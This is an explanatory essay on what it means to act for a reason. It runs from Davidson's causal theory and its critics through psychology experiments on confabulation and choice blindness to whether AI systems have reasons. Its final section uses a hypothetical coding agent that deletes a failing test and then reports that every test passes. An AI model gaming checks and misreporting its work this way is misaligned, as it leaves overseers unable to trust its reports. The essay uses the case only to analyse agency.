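Someone can have a primary reason for an action, and perform the action, but not for that reason. The loan officer wants to avoid risky loans and believes that refusing this applicant will avoid one. She has a complete primary reason to refuse, and she does refuse, but this may not be why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives another example. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get either at Gus the Barber's, but he goes there for the haircut. Both pairs of attitude and belief make sense of the trip, but only his desire for a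 haircut and the belief that he can get one at Gus's explain it.

Davidson concludes that the pair that explains the action is the one that caused it. His account therefore sets two conditions. An agent did *A* for reason *R* only if

1. *R* consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that *A* is of that kind, and
2. *R* caused *A*.

Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says this is an argument from the lack of an alternative. Davidson's opponents did offer one. A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm before a turn. We understand the movement when we learn that the driver is signalling, and Melden thought this redescription explains it without any mention of causes. Davidson agrees that we redescribe the action. But the driver could know that he ought to signal, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. The circumstances show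 that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not whether he raised it for that reason.

Melden also argued that an intention can't cause an action, because a cause must be logically separate from its effect and nobody can signal intentionally without intending to signal. The encyclopedia's counterexample is sunburn. A burn only counts as sunburn if the sun caused it, yet the sunshine and the burn are separate things. Others objected that causation requires laws, and there is no law that people with a certain reason will act on it. Davidson replied that a law may exist even if we can't state it in the terms we used to describe the cause and effect. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about newspaper pages, or expect the true law to mention hurricanes and catastrophes.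 Similarly, the laws behind an action might be about neurons.

Philosophers who reject Davidson's conclusion need another way to tell Larry's two reasons apart, and some appeal to counterfactuals. In an example from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. She would still have eaten it if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, so her reason was that it was healthy. Löhrer and Sehon hold that these counterfactuals are true because of the purpose of her action, not because of causes inside her.

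By Woodward's test, though, a factor that makes this kind of difference is a cause, so the two sides may be closer than they seem. The counterfactuals also fail to identify the reason in some cases. Suppose the loan officer refused because of the applicant's accent, but would have refused because of the missed payments if the accent had been different. Changing the accent alone would not change her decision, and neither would removing the missed payments alone, even though she acted only on the accent. Woodward's test, in its simplest form, has the same problem with the colleague in the lending example, so this case does little to support Davidson.

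### The climber who lets go

Davidson found a problem with treating his two conditions as a full definition. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could get rid of both by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His favourable attitude and matching belief together cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally, and his wish to be rid of the weight is not the reason for which he lets go. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right states of mind cause the right movement in the wrong way.

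The route can also go wrong outside the body. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser handle this case fairly well by requiring that the result come about roughly as the agent planned, since the gunman didn't plan to kill with a stampede. David Armstrong had proposed something similar. But this requirement doesn't help with the climber, who never formed a plan.

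For cases like the climber's, Mele suggests that an intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing like a fit of nerves in between. But some steps always come between an intention and a moving hand, including signals down the arm, and we would need to know which of them are harmless.

Other philosophers look at how the movement responds to circumstances. Someone who drops a rope on purpose will open his hand wider if the rope sticks to his glove, and will deal with the safety latch if he notices that it still fastens the rope to his hips. The frightened climber's hands don't adjust in either way. Harry Frankfurt held that the agent must be guiding the movement while it happens, and thought it a mistake to look only at what comes before an action. Kieran Setiya builds guidance into a causal account by requiring that the desire continue to direct the behaviour it has caused.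 Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, would rather give up causal theories and start from control.

One can also say that the reason must cause the action "in the right way" and leave science to find out what that way is. Speaks calls this the modest response, and asks whether it leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. Davidson himself wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the agent's reasons for it.

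The climber example is less a problem for Davidson's 1963 argument than for attempts to define acting for a reason. Davidson had argued only that a reason must be a cause, and had said in a footnote that his two conditions were not jointly sufficient. The idea that an action should respond to circumstances seems useful even if it doesn't completely solve the puzzle, because we can check whether an action does respond. For example, a loan officer says she refused a loan because of three missed payments, and then learns that the bank recorded them by mistake. If the missed payments were her reason, she should at least reconsider. If she looks for another ground to refuse instead, they probably weren't.

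### Was it the thing to do?

Davidson lists William Dray, a philosopher of history, among his opponents. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), Dray argued that historians explain what people did without appealing to laws of behaviour. To explain why a general retreated, for example, a historian reconstructs the situation as the general saw it, with his aims and his beliefs about the enemy, until we can see that retreating was the thing to do. On Dray's view, the explanation is then complete.

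Carl Hempel replied in a lecture in December 1961. If retreating was the thing to do, then the general had good grounds for it, but plenty of generals have had good grounds for a retreat and stayed where they were. So Dray's account doesn't yet explain why this one retreated. Hempel thought that a further premise would close the gap:

1. The general was in situation *C*, with certain aims and beliefs.
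2. The general was a rational agent.
3. In situation *C*, any rational agent will retreat.
4. Therefore, the general retreated.

This argument, too, contains something like a law, as Hempel's theory of explanation requires. He was willing to weaken the third premise to a claim about what rational agents tend to do.

Davidson agreed with Hempel that explanations by reasons are causal, but he didn't think the second premise could support them in the way Hempel wanted. If being rational is a character trait, some people lack it, and everyone else is sometimes irrational. Yet even the most irrational action has its reason, and we can often say what it was. We could instead say only that the general was rational with respect to these beliefs and desires at that moment, but it is hard to see how anyone could test this except by seeing whether he acted on them.

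Davidson had spent about three years on experiments meant to show whether people choose rationally, and came away doubting that such experiments could show it. He describes one by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their subjects chose between *A*, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and *B*, $400 for certain. They also chose between *C*, a one in ten chance of $1,000, and *D*, a one in five chance of $400. Almost everybody preferred *B* to *A*, and *C* to *D*. Let *u* stand for how much someone values a sum of money, with nothing valued at 0. According to decision theory, a rational person multiplies each value by its probability and picks the larger result. The two preferences then require

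*B* over *A*: *u*(400) > ½ *u*(1,000)

*C* over *D*: ⅒ *u*(1,000) > ⅕ *u*(400), which means that ½ *u*(1,000) > *u*(400)

They can't both be true, so nearly all the subjects seem irrational. But Tversky pointed out that the theory still holds if we describe the outcomes differently. Someone who picks *A* and gets nothing has also given up a guaranteed $400, which may well be worse than getting nothing from a long shot. Whether the subjects count as rational depends on how we describe their options, and we can nearly always find a description that makes them rational.

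Davidson thinks the testable part of an explanation by reasons is what it implies about the individual. If President Ford compromised on an energy bill to win favour with voters, we can infer what else to expect from him, but very little about people in general.

The loan officer is a problem for Dray as well. Given the missed payments and the bank's aims, refusing was the thing to do, and she knew it. Dray could insist that the historian include only the considerations on which the agent really acted, but he would then have to explain what "acted on" means, which was Davidson's question. Still, Dray was right, and Davidson agrees, that tiredness may help explain a refusal without showing what the officer saw in refusing, whereas an explanation that gives her reason does show this. Davidson says every such explanation also justifies the action, in the "somewhat anaemic" sense that there was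 something to be said for it from the agent's point of view.

### What was she thinking about?

Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind. Jonathan Dancy objected in 2000 that an agent's reasons are what she considers in deciding, not her states of mind. An honest loan officer deciding on an application thinks about the applicant and his payments, and not usually about her own beliefs.

Dancy's main argument, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the premise that it must be possible to act for a good reason. Good reasons for refusing a loan are facts, such as the fact that the applicant has missed three payments. If motivating reasons are always states of mind, then the reason for which someone acts is never one of the reasons in favour of acting, which Dancy took to be absurd. His opponents can reply that to act for a good reason is to be in a state of mind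 whose content is a good reason. This reply, which Susanne Mantel has developed, gives up the assumption that the motivating reason and the good reason must be the same thing.

An example from Alvarez shows why the difference between a belief and its content matters. Suppose I suffer from paranoid delusions and believe that MI5 is following me. The content of my belief, that MI5 is following me, seems to me to be a reason to go about in disguise, whereas the fact that I believe it is a reason to see a psychiatrist.

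Part of the dispute is about words. Stephen Darwall pointed out that Michael Smith uses "motivating reason" for what explains an action, which he takes to be a desire paired with a belief, while Dancy uses it for the consideration in light of which the agent acted. Both could be right, since the missed payments can be the honest officer's motivating reason and the fact that she knew about them can be an explanatory reason. Davidson's primary reasons also fit better as explanatory reasons.

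False beliefs make it harder to reconcile the different views of what a reason is. Suppose the file is wrong because a clerk entered another customer's missed payments under the applicant's name, and the applicant has never missed a payment. The honest officer reads the file, believes it and refuses the application. What was her reason for refusing?

| | Her motivating reason | What explains the refusal |
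|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Her attitude to risky loans and her belief that this was one | The same attitude and belief |
| Dancy in 2000 | That he had missed three payments | That he had missed three payments |
| Dancy in 2014 | That he had missed three payments | That she refused for that reason |
| Alvarez | None, only an apparent reason | That she believed he had missed three payments |

Davidson can explain actions based on false beliefs, since a false belief can cause an action as easily as a true one. Dancy holds that a consideration can motivate someone without being true. In 2000 he also held that it could explain the person's action, so that "the officer refused because the applicant had missed three payments" could be a correct explanation even if the applicant had missed none. Most philosophers rejected this, because something that didn't happen can't explain anything. By 2014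 Dancy had changed his mind. He now explains the refusal by the fact that the officer refused *for the reason that* the applicant had missed three payments, which can be a fact even if the payments were all on time.

Alvarez holds that all reasons are facts. There was no fact about missed payments for the officer to act on, so on this view there was no reason, only something she mistook for one. In Alvarez's example, Sarah buys a new phone because she thinks somebody has stolen hers. The fact that she thinks so explains the purchase, but if nobody stole the phone, she was mistaken in thinking she had a reason to buy another.

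The way people talk seems to favour Alvarez. It sounds contradictory to say "her reason was that he had missed three payments, but he hadn't missed any", but not to say "she believed that he had missed three payments, but he hadn't". However, Alvarez has to say that this officer acted for no motivating reason, although she reasoned exactly as she would have done with a correct file and could not have told the difference. The encyclopedia raises the suspicion that the two are only choosing different labels, and suggests that the answer depends on whether we have a single notion of a reason for every context. Either way, Dancy and Alvarez don't disagree about anything the officer thought or did. The bank should tell the applicant "because we believed that you had missed three payments", so that he can reply that the bank was wrong.

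### Three tests for a human explanation

These arguments suggest three things to check when someone says that a person acted for a certain reason.

The first test is that the agent held the consideration. If the officer never opened the file, then the missed payments were not her reason, however good a reason they were. Nearly everyone accepts some version of this test, but philosophers disagree about how strong it should be. Dancy requires only that the agent believed the consideration. Peter Unger, John Hyman, Jennifer Hornsby and John McDowell think that nobody can act in the light of a fact without knowing it. Against them, Dustin Locke describes a man driving through countryside full of fake barns, which are just painted fronts, who happens to see the one real barn. Most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Locke thinks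 that if the man turns towards it, he is still guided by the fact that there is a barn there.

Next, the agent must have seen the consideration as counting in favour of the action. An officer may know about three missed payments but regard them as irrelevant because the applicant was in hospital at the time. Alvarez and Dancy both require the agent to have seen the consideration this way, but Davidson asks for less. The man in his example has an urge to drink paint but never thinks that doing so is worthwhile. Anscombe would have kept asking him what was desirable about drinking paint, and if he had no answer at all, she would have said that we don't understand him.

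Finally, the consideration must have been operative: the agent must have acted because of it. The prejudiced officer's explanation passes the other two tests but fails this one. All sides need some distinction between operative considerations and others, but they disagree about what makes a consideration operative. Davidson says that the reason, or the agent's having it, must cause the action, and the climber example shows that it must do so in the right way. Anscombe denied that motives are causes, Alvarez rejects the view that the reasons for which we act are causes, and Löhrer and Sehon rely on counterfactuals about the agent's purposes.

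The officer can usually tell us what she knew and what she thought of it. It is less clear that she can tell us which consideration she acted on, and we need experiments to find out how often people get this wrong. Davidson thought that we can be mistaken especially when we have two reasons and like one of them better. In his example, someone who poisons Charles wants to save him pain but also wants him out of the way. Whichever theory is correct, we can look for evidence beyond what the agent says. It would help to know how the officer treated other applicants who had missed three payments but spoke with an accent she liked.

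## How accurately do people explain their own choices?

A loan officer who has just refused an application can usually say why at once. But if we ask how she remembered her mother's maiden name, she will probably say that it just came to her. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson were struck by this contrast. Psychologists already had good evidence that people can't observe how they remember a name or judge a distance. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people can't observe how they make choices either, and that their ready answers have another source.

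They argued for three conclusions:

1. People often can't report accurately how something influenced their judgement or choice. Sometimes they don't know that the influence was there, or that their own response has changed.
2. When people explain a response, they may not be consulting any memory of how they arrived at it. They may be judging which causes are plausible, using theories about behaviour that they already held.
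3. People's explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the theory they applied happens to fit the case.

In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or thought the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

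In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Some of them were probably right, because at these rates about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue.

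People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had made the scene more moving. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted that it would have this effect.

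### Comparing people with outside observers

That last result suggests a way to test where explanations come from. If people look inward to explain their responses, their explanations should be more accurate than those of outsiders who can only guess.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made this comparison in an experiment. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant and then said how each of these five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

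The table gives correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
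| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as good, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, both groups did about equally badly. Most people know that excellent grades make someone seem intelligent, but fewer would guess that we tend to judge people more favourably when we expect to meet them.

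Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories. They give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most disliked weren't there. Under the stricter standard they proposed, someone is aware of an influence only if she reports it more accurately than an observer who has a general description of the situation. So a correct explanation isn't evidence of privileged access if a stranger could have given it.

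A person's explanation of their own choice can be a *confabulation*, a sincere account of their behaviour that they don't realise is ungrounded. A confabulation can still be true by luck.

The comparison with observers is the most important part of Nisbett and Wilson's case, but the correlations behind it are imprecise. Each is based on only five details, so it could easily come out near zero even if the true relationship were fairly strong. Critics later objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the experiment and found evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

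Nisbett and Wilson pointed out other weaknesses themselves. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they turned out to be no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They accepted that a person knows better than an observer what she feels, intends and is paying attention to, but they doubted that she can observe how these things lead to a choice.

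### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment can't show that any particular shopper was wrong, since someone may have had another reason for taking the pair on the right. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals whose explanations could not be true.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph and used a card trick to hand over the wrong one. The participant was then holding a picture of the woman they had rejected, and had to say why they had chosen her.

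Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%). Including switches that participants later said they had noticed, Johansson and colleagues put the total at no more than 26%. They called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Participants missed switches between faces that looked quite different as often as switches between similar faces, but they noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose.

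Some explanations mentioned features that only the switched face had. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might give her dark hair as the reason. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when a participant said "because she smiled" about a woman with a solemn expression. Three raters who didn't know which choices had been switched scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for real and switched choices. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson and his colleagues compared the words people had used in the two cases and found very few differences.

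Johansson and colleagues considered the radical interpretation that people normally confabulate, even when they explain choices they really made. The similarity between the explanations doesn't establish that. Someone who chose a woman's picture because of her dark hair can give the same explanation as someone who was tricked into thinking they had chosen it, and the first person's explanation is true. But we can't tell the two explanations apart by their wording, their detail or the speaker's confidence. In the terms used earlier for AI systems, both are plausible but only the first is faithful.

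### Did they really not notice?

Other researchers have reproduced choice blindness many times. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that it occurs in various domains, and that people may even like a rejected option more after receiving it as their own choice.

How often people notice that their choice has been switched varies widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of switches between neutral faces but 18% between sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of switches on the spot, but the rate rose to more than 50% when researchers asked afterwards. Children who chose between toys detected 51% to 63% on the spot.

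The adolescents' results suggest that some people notice the switch but don't report it. They might think they misremembered, or not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. In three experiments, participants were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*).

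Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested directly whether people notice swapped choices without saying so. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps immediately. Later, they looked at a sheet showing all the pairs and picked out 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. Ten people had never objected during the experiment, but they picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen.

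If those eight people remembered correctly, they knew they were defending a choice they hadn't made, so they weren't confabulating. The researchers also found that participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised, widened after unreported swaps as well as reported ones.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people who show choice blindness may often notice a swap but be reluctant to say so. Their evidence is weaker for faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces and objected to 60% of the swaps. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they let pass. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither reported nor identified, but it is debatable whether this means they knew, since researchers who found the same effect earlier attributed it to mental effort without awareness. It is also easier to suspect a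 computer error than a card trick, and Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to the original method.

Some of the original participants probably noticed the switch and didn't mention it, but nobody knows how many. The experiment still shows that people can produce fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make, but it no longer gives a reliable estimate of how often they believe those reasons.

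### Did the experimenters ask the right question?

People sometimes sincerely fail to mention an influence because the question doesn't draw out what they know. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed research that gives unconscious influences a large role in decisions, and argued that much of it relies on inadequate tests of awareness. A good test should ask about the information that guided the decision, come soon after the decision, and be sensitive enough to pick up whatever the person knows. In a commentary, Dijksterhuis, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks had drawn on a biased sample of the literature, at least in the areas the commentators felt able to judge.

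The stocking experiment shows why the choice of question matters. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position had an effect, but they suggested that people might have been "shopping around", looking from left to right and holding off on choosing until they had seen the later pairs. Suppose a shopper did this and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the best so far. She would often end up with the pair on the right because she saw it last, without ever considering its position. If she then denied that position had influenced her, she would be wrong about the cause of her choice, even though she had reported her thinking accurately.

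*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptics misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. They look for the psychological causes of the decision process, when they should ask whether people can observe the process itself. They also confuse introspection with other ways of answering a question, such as reasoning about one's behaviour or recalling it. On this view, the shoppers' mistakes don't show that introspection is untrustworthy.

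That may be a good defence of introspection, but it is a weaker defence of people's explanations. We usually ask people to explain a choice after they have made it, so they have to answer from memory or work out what must have happened. If those methods often mislead them, the applicant at the bank will often get a wrong answer, even if introspection could have revealed the right one at the time.

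### Do the shoppers have reasons after all?

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, objects that psychologists have confused the reasons for which people act with other factors that move them to act. In the terms of the previous section, they have treated explanatory reasons as motivating reasons. Sandis argues that people often correctly state which considerations they acted on but are largely unaware of why they took those considerations to be reasons. A shopper might really have chosen a pair of stockings because it seemed sheerer, even if it seemed so only because she saw it last. Sandis adds that this matters in morality and law because our judgements about what someone intended, knew or foresaw depend partly on the reasons we ascribe to them.

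The objection works well for the tired loan officer, who refuses an application at one in the afternoon that she would have approved at nine in the morning. The missed payments may still be her reason, while tiredness explains why they seemed decisive. If she tells the applicant only about the payments, her explanation is incomplete but not false.

It is harder to apply to the stockings. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* points out that the pairs were identical, and infers that people in general would not have preferred one because of a reason they perceived. That doesn't seem to follow, because identical objects can look different, and people can act on false beliefs, like the honest officer who relied on a file containing another customer's missed payments. If the shopper believed that her pair was sheerer before she chose, and chose it because of that belief,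 her explanation passes all three tests from the previous section. If the thought occurred to her only when the interviewer asked, it wasn't operative. Nisbett and Wilson's results don't show which happened.

Sandis's argument applies less well to other experiments. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half the students saw him being warm, and half saw him being rigid and intolerant. His accent was essentially the same in both interviews, but most students who saw him being warm found it attractive, and most of the others found it irritating. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their opinion of his accent. They said that his accent had made them like him less, which seems to reverse cause and effect. The students were asked explicitly about causes, so their answers can't be defended by saying that they knew their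 reasons.

Choice blindness is an even clearer case. A participant who chose a blonde woman cannot have chosen her for her dark hair. If he sincerely says he did, he is wrong about his reason as well as its background.

Sandis's distinction doesn't help the prejudiced loan officer either if she now sincerely believes that she acted on the missed payments, when she acted on where the applicant came from. It only helps people who name the right consideration but don't know why it moved them. To find out how many people name the right one, we need an experiment that measures what each person relied on.

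### A hundred choices each

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, run as five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first three studies, participants made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

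To work out what each person had relied on, the researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices. The most complete model resembles the lending rule from the beginning:

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Each *x* is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. For example, suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for kitchen quality, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9.

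Home A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.415

Home B: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.405

This person narrowly prefers A. But many people simplify the calculation. Someone who counts size and kitchen equally will choose B, by 1.2 to 0.7. Others base their choice on a single attribute, or consider only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Because different weights and methods lead to different choices, researchers can estimate from 100 choices which weights and method a person used. Only 40% of participants used the complete method. Earlier studies assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues say this probably gave a misleading picture of how much people know about their choices.

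After choosing, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used each of the three shortcuts. The researchers compared each person's reported weights with the weights that best fitted that person's choices.

In two further studies, paid observers each saw all the choices made by one of the original participants and estimated that person's weights and method. The observers received a bonus for accuracy, unlike the participants, who had estimated their own without one.

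| Choices | Participants | Participants' weights: mean correlation | Observers' estimates: mean correlation | Participants who named the right method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | no observers | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | about 0.32 | 47% |

The figures for homes are slightly inflated because about half of those participants had relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect score just by naming it. When such people are excluded, the three correlations for participants fall to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, which is still high. Participants knew less about their method. They did better than chance (about 17%), but in each study more than half got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong.

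The observers' results matter most for Nisbett and Wilson's argument. Nisbett and Wilson gave their observers only a general description of the situation, whereas these observers saw 100 actual choices and had money at stake. For homes, participants' reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did, and for films they explained five times as much. Participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method, although this advantage was less consistent across measures.

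So people can meet the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for awareness, but they don't necessarily do it by looking inward. Someone choosing a flat might remember earlier searches, or have a theory about herself that an observer lacks, such as that she would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between choosers and observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at judging people of similar age and background. But they say they haven't ruled it out. It may not matter much to the person asking why, since either way the chooser knows something that an observer doesn't.

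Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the results. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. The group's forecast for methods, 36%, was almost exactly right. Many experts had evidently become more sceptical about self-knowledge than these results warrant, and people who cite human confabulation to defend opaque AI systems may be making the same mistake.

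People's accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers measured reasoning ability, attention and how much insight people believed they had into themselves, among other things, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. People's sense that they understand themselves is a poor guide to whether they do, as Rozenblit and Keil found for zips and can openers.

### When to trust the answer

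Morris and colleagues tested attributes that participants could see in a table, while Nisbett and Wilson mostly tested influences that people would hardly think to mention, so both results can be right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people's explanations to be accurate when the real influences are plausible and easy to notice, and few other plausible causes could mislead them.

The homes and films met the first two conditions but not the third. All nine attributes were plausible reasons for choosing a home, so you couldn't tell from a general theory of what people want in a home which ones a particular person had relied on. People could often say which ones they had relied on, and this is probably the best evidence that self-explanation can be more than a good guess.

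People are least reliable at explaining how the circumstances of a judgment affected it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the effects of the order in which they see things, an object's position and its contrast with whatever came just before. They also expected people to miss small causes with large effects, and the influence of things that didn't happen, such as not getting a friendly greeting. Insomniacs in one experiment blamed their sleeplessness on stress or even neurosis, and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular bedtimes. Explanations become less accurate after a delay, because people forget what influenced them and instead name whatever cause seems likely.

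Training can help people report accurately on their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave to different indicators. They attributed this to rules that these professionals had learned, and suggested testing the idea by asking a stockbroker to estimate the weights that another stockbroker uses. If those estimates predict the first stockbroker's own choices as well as his reports about himself do, then his reports reflect what his profession taught him rather than insight into his own thinking.

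Morris and colleagues point out that real choices rarely come as tables of attributes, and that their participants made many low-stakes decisions in a row. They also warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they might not want to know about their biases or to admit them.

A loan officer's work resembles these experiments in some respects. The missed payments and the income are in the file, the bank has taught her how to assess them, and the applicant can ask her soon after the decision. She is probably a fairly good source on how much the missed payments counted, but she is a poor source on whether the time of day or the previous application affected her. She can easily notice the applicant's accent but may not want to believe that it mattered, and the experiments with homes and films didn't test whether people can recognise that kind of influence.

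## Can an AI system act for reasons?

A loan officer may be wrong about why she refused an application, but hardly anyone doubts that she had a reason. With an AI system, we first have to ask whether it can have reasons.

Suppose the bank uses a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands until it finishes a task. Someone has mistyped the lending rule, so the code subtracts 4 points for each missed payment instead of 3. A test in the bank's software checks that an applicant with an income of 4 and two missed payments scores 2. The faulty code gives 8 − 8 = 0, so the test fails. A programmer tells the agent to make all the tests pass. The agent deletes the failing test, runs the others and reports that every test passes.

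One explanation of why the agent deleted the test is that it wanted a report with no failures and believed that deleting the test would produce one. That would be a complete primary reason in Davidson's sense. But this talk of wanting and believing may not be literal, just as it isn't when people say that a car doesn't want to start.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by asking how we predict what things will do. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains that he distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, we predict a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. Nobody can do that for a model with billions of weights. From the *design stance*, we assume that a system will do what its makers designed it to do. We can then predict that the agent will work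 on the failing test, but not that it will delete the test.

When we take the *intentional stance*, we credit a system with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, we expect a thirsty animal that can see a pool to walk towards it, unless the animal believes a predator is waiting there. Similarly, if we credit the agent with wanting a report with no failures and knowing that a deleted test can't fail, we can expect it to consider deleting the test.

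Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 in an informal experiment. He asked where the novelist Balzac married, and the program answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, said his bride was in Berdychiv that day, and recommended the town to an imaginary fan who wanted to see where her favourite author had married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by crediting the program with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. The belief wasn't entirely stable, since in another trial the program answered Paris.

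Dennett warned against attributing more beliefs and desires to a system than we need to predict its behaviour. A thermostat can't tell a room from anything else, so we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms. Likewise, we shouldn't claim that the agent wanted to fool the programmer if we can predict everything it does by assuming it wanted a clean report.

Philosophers disagree about what successful predictions establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. On that reading, "it wanted a clean report" is only a useful way of speaking. Dennett made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

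Frankish calls views like Dennett's *shallow*, because they treat a belief as a disposition of the whole system, like a character trait. *Deep* theories treat beliefs and desires as internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a position in between. He thinks the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system really is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

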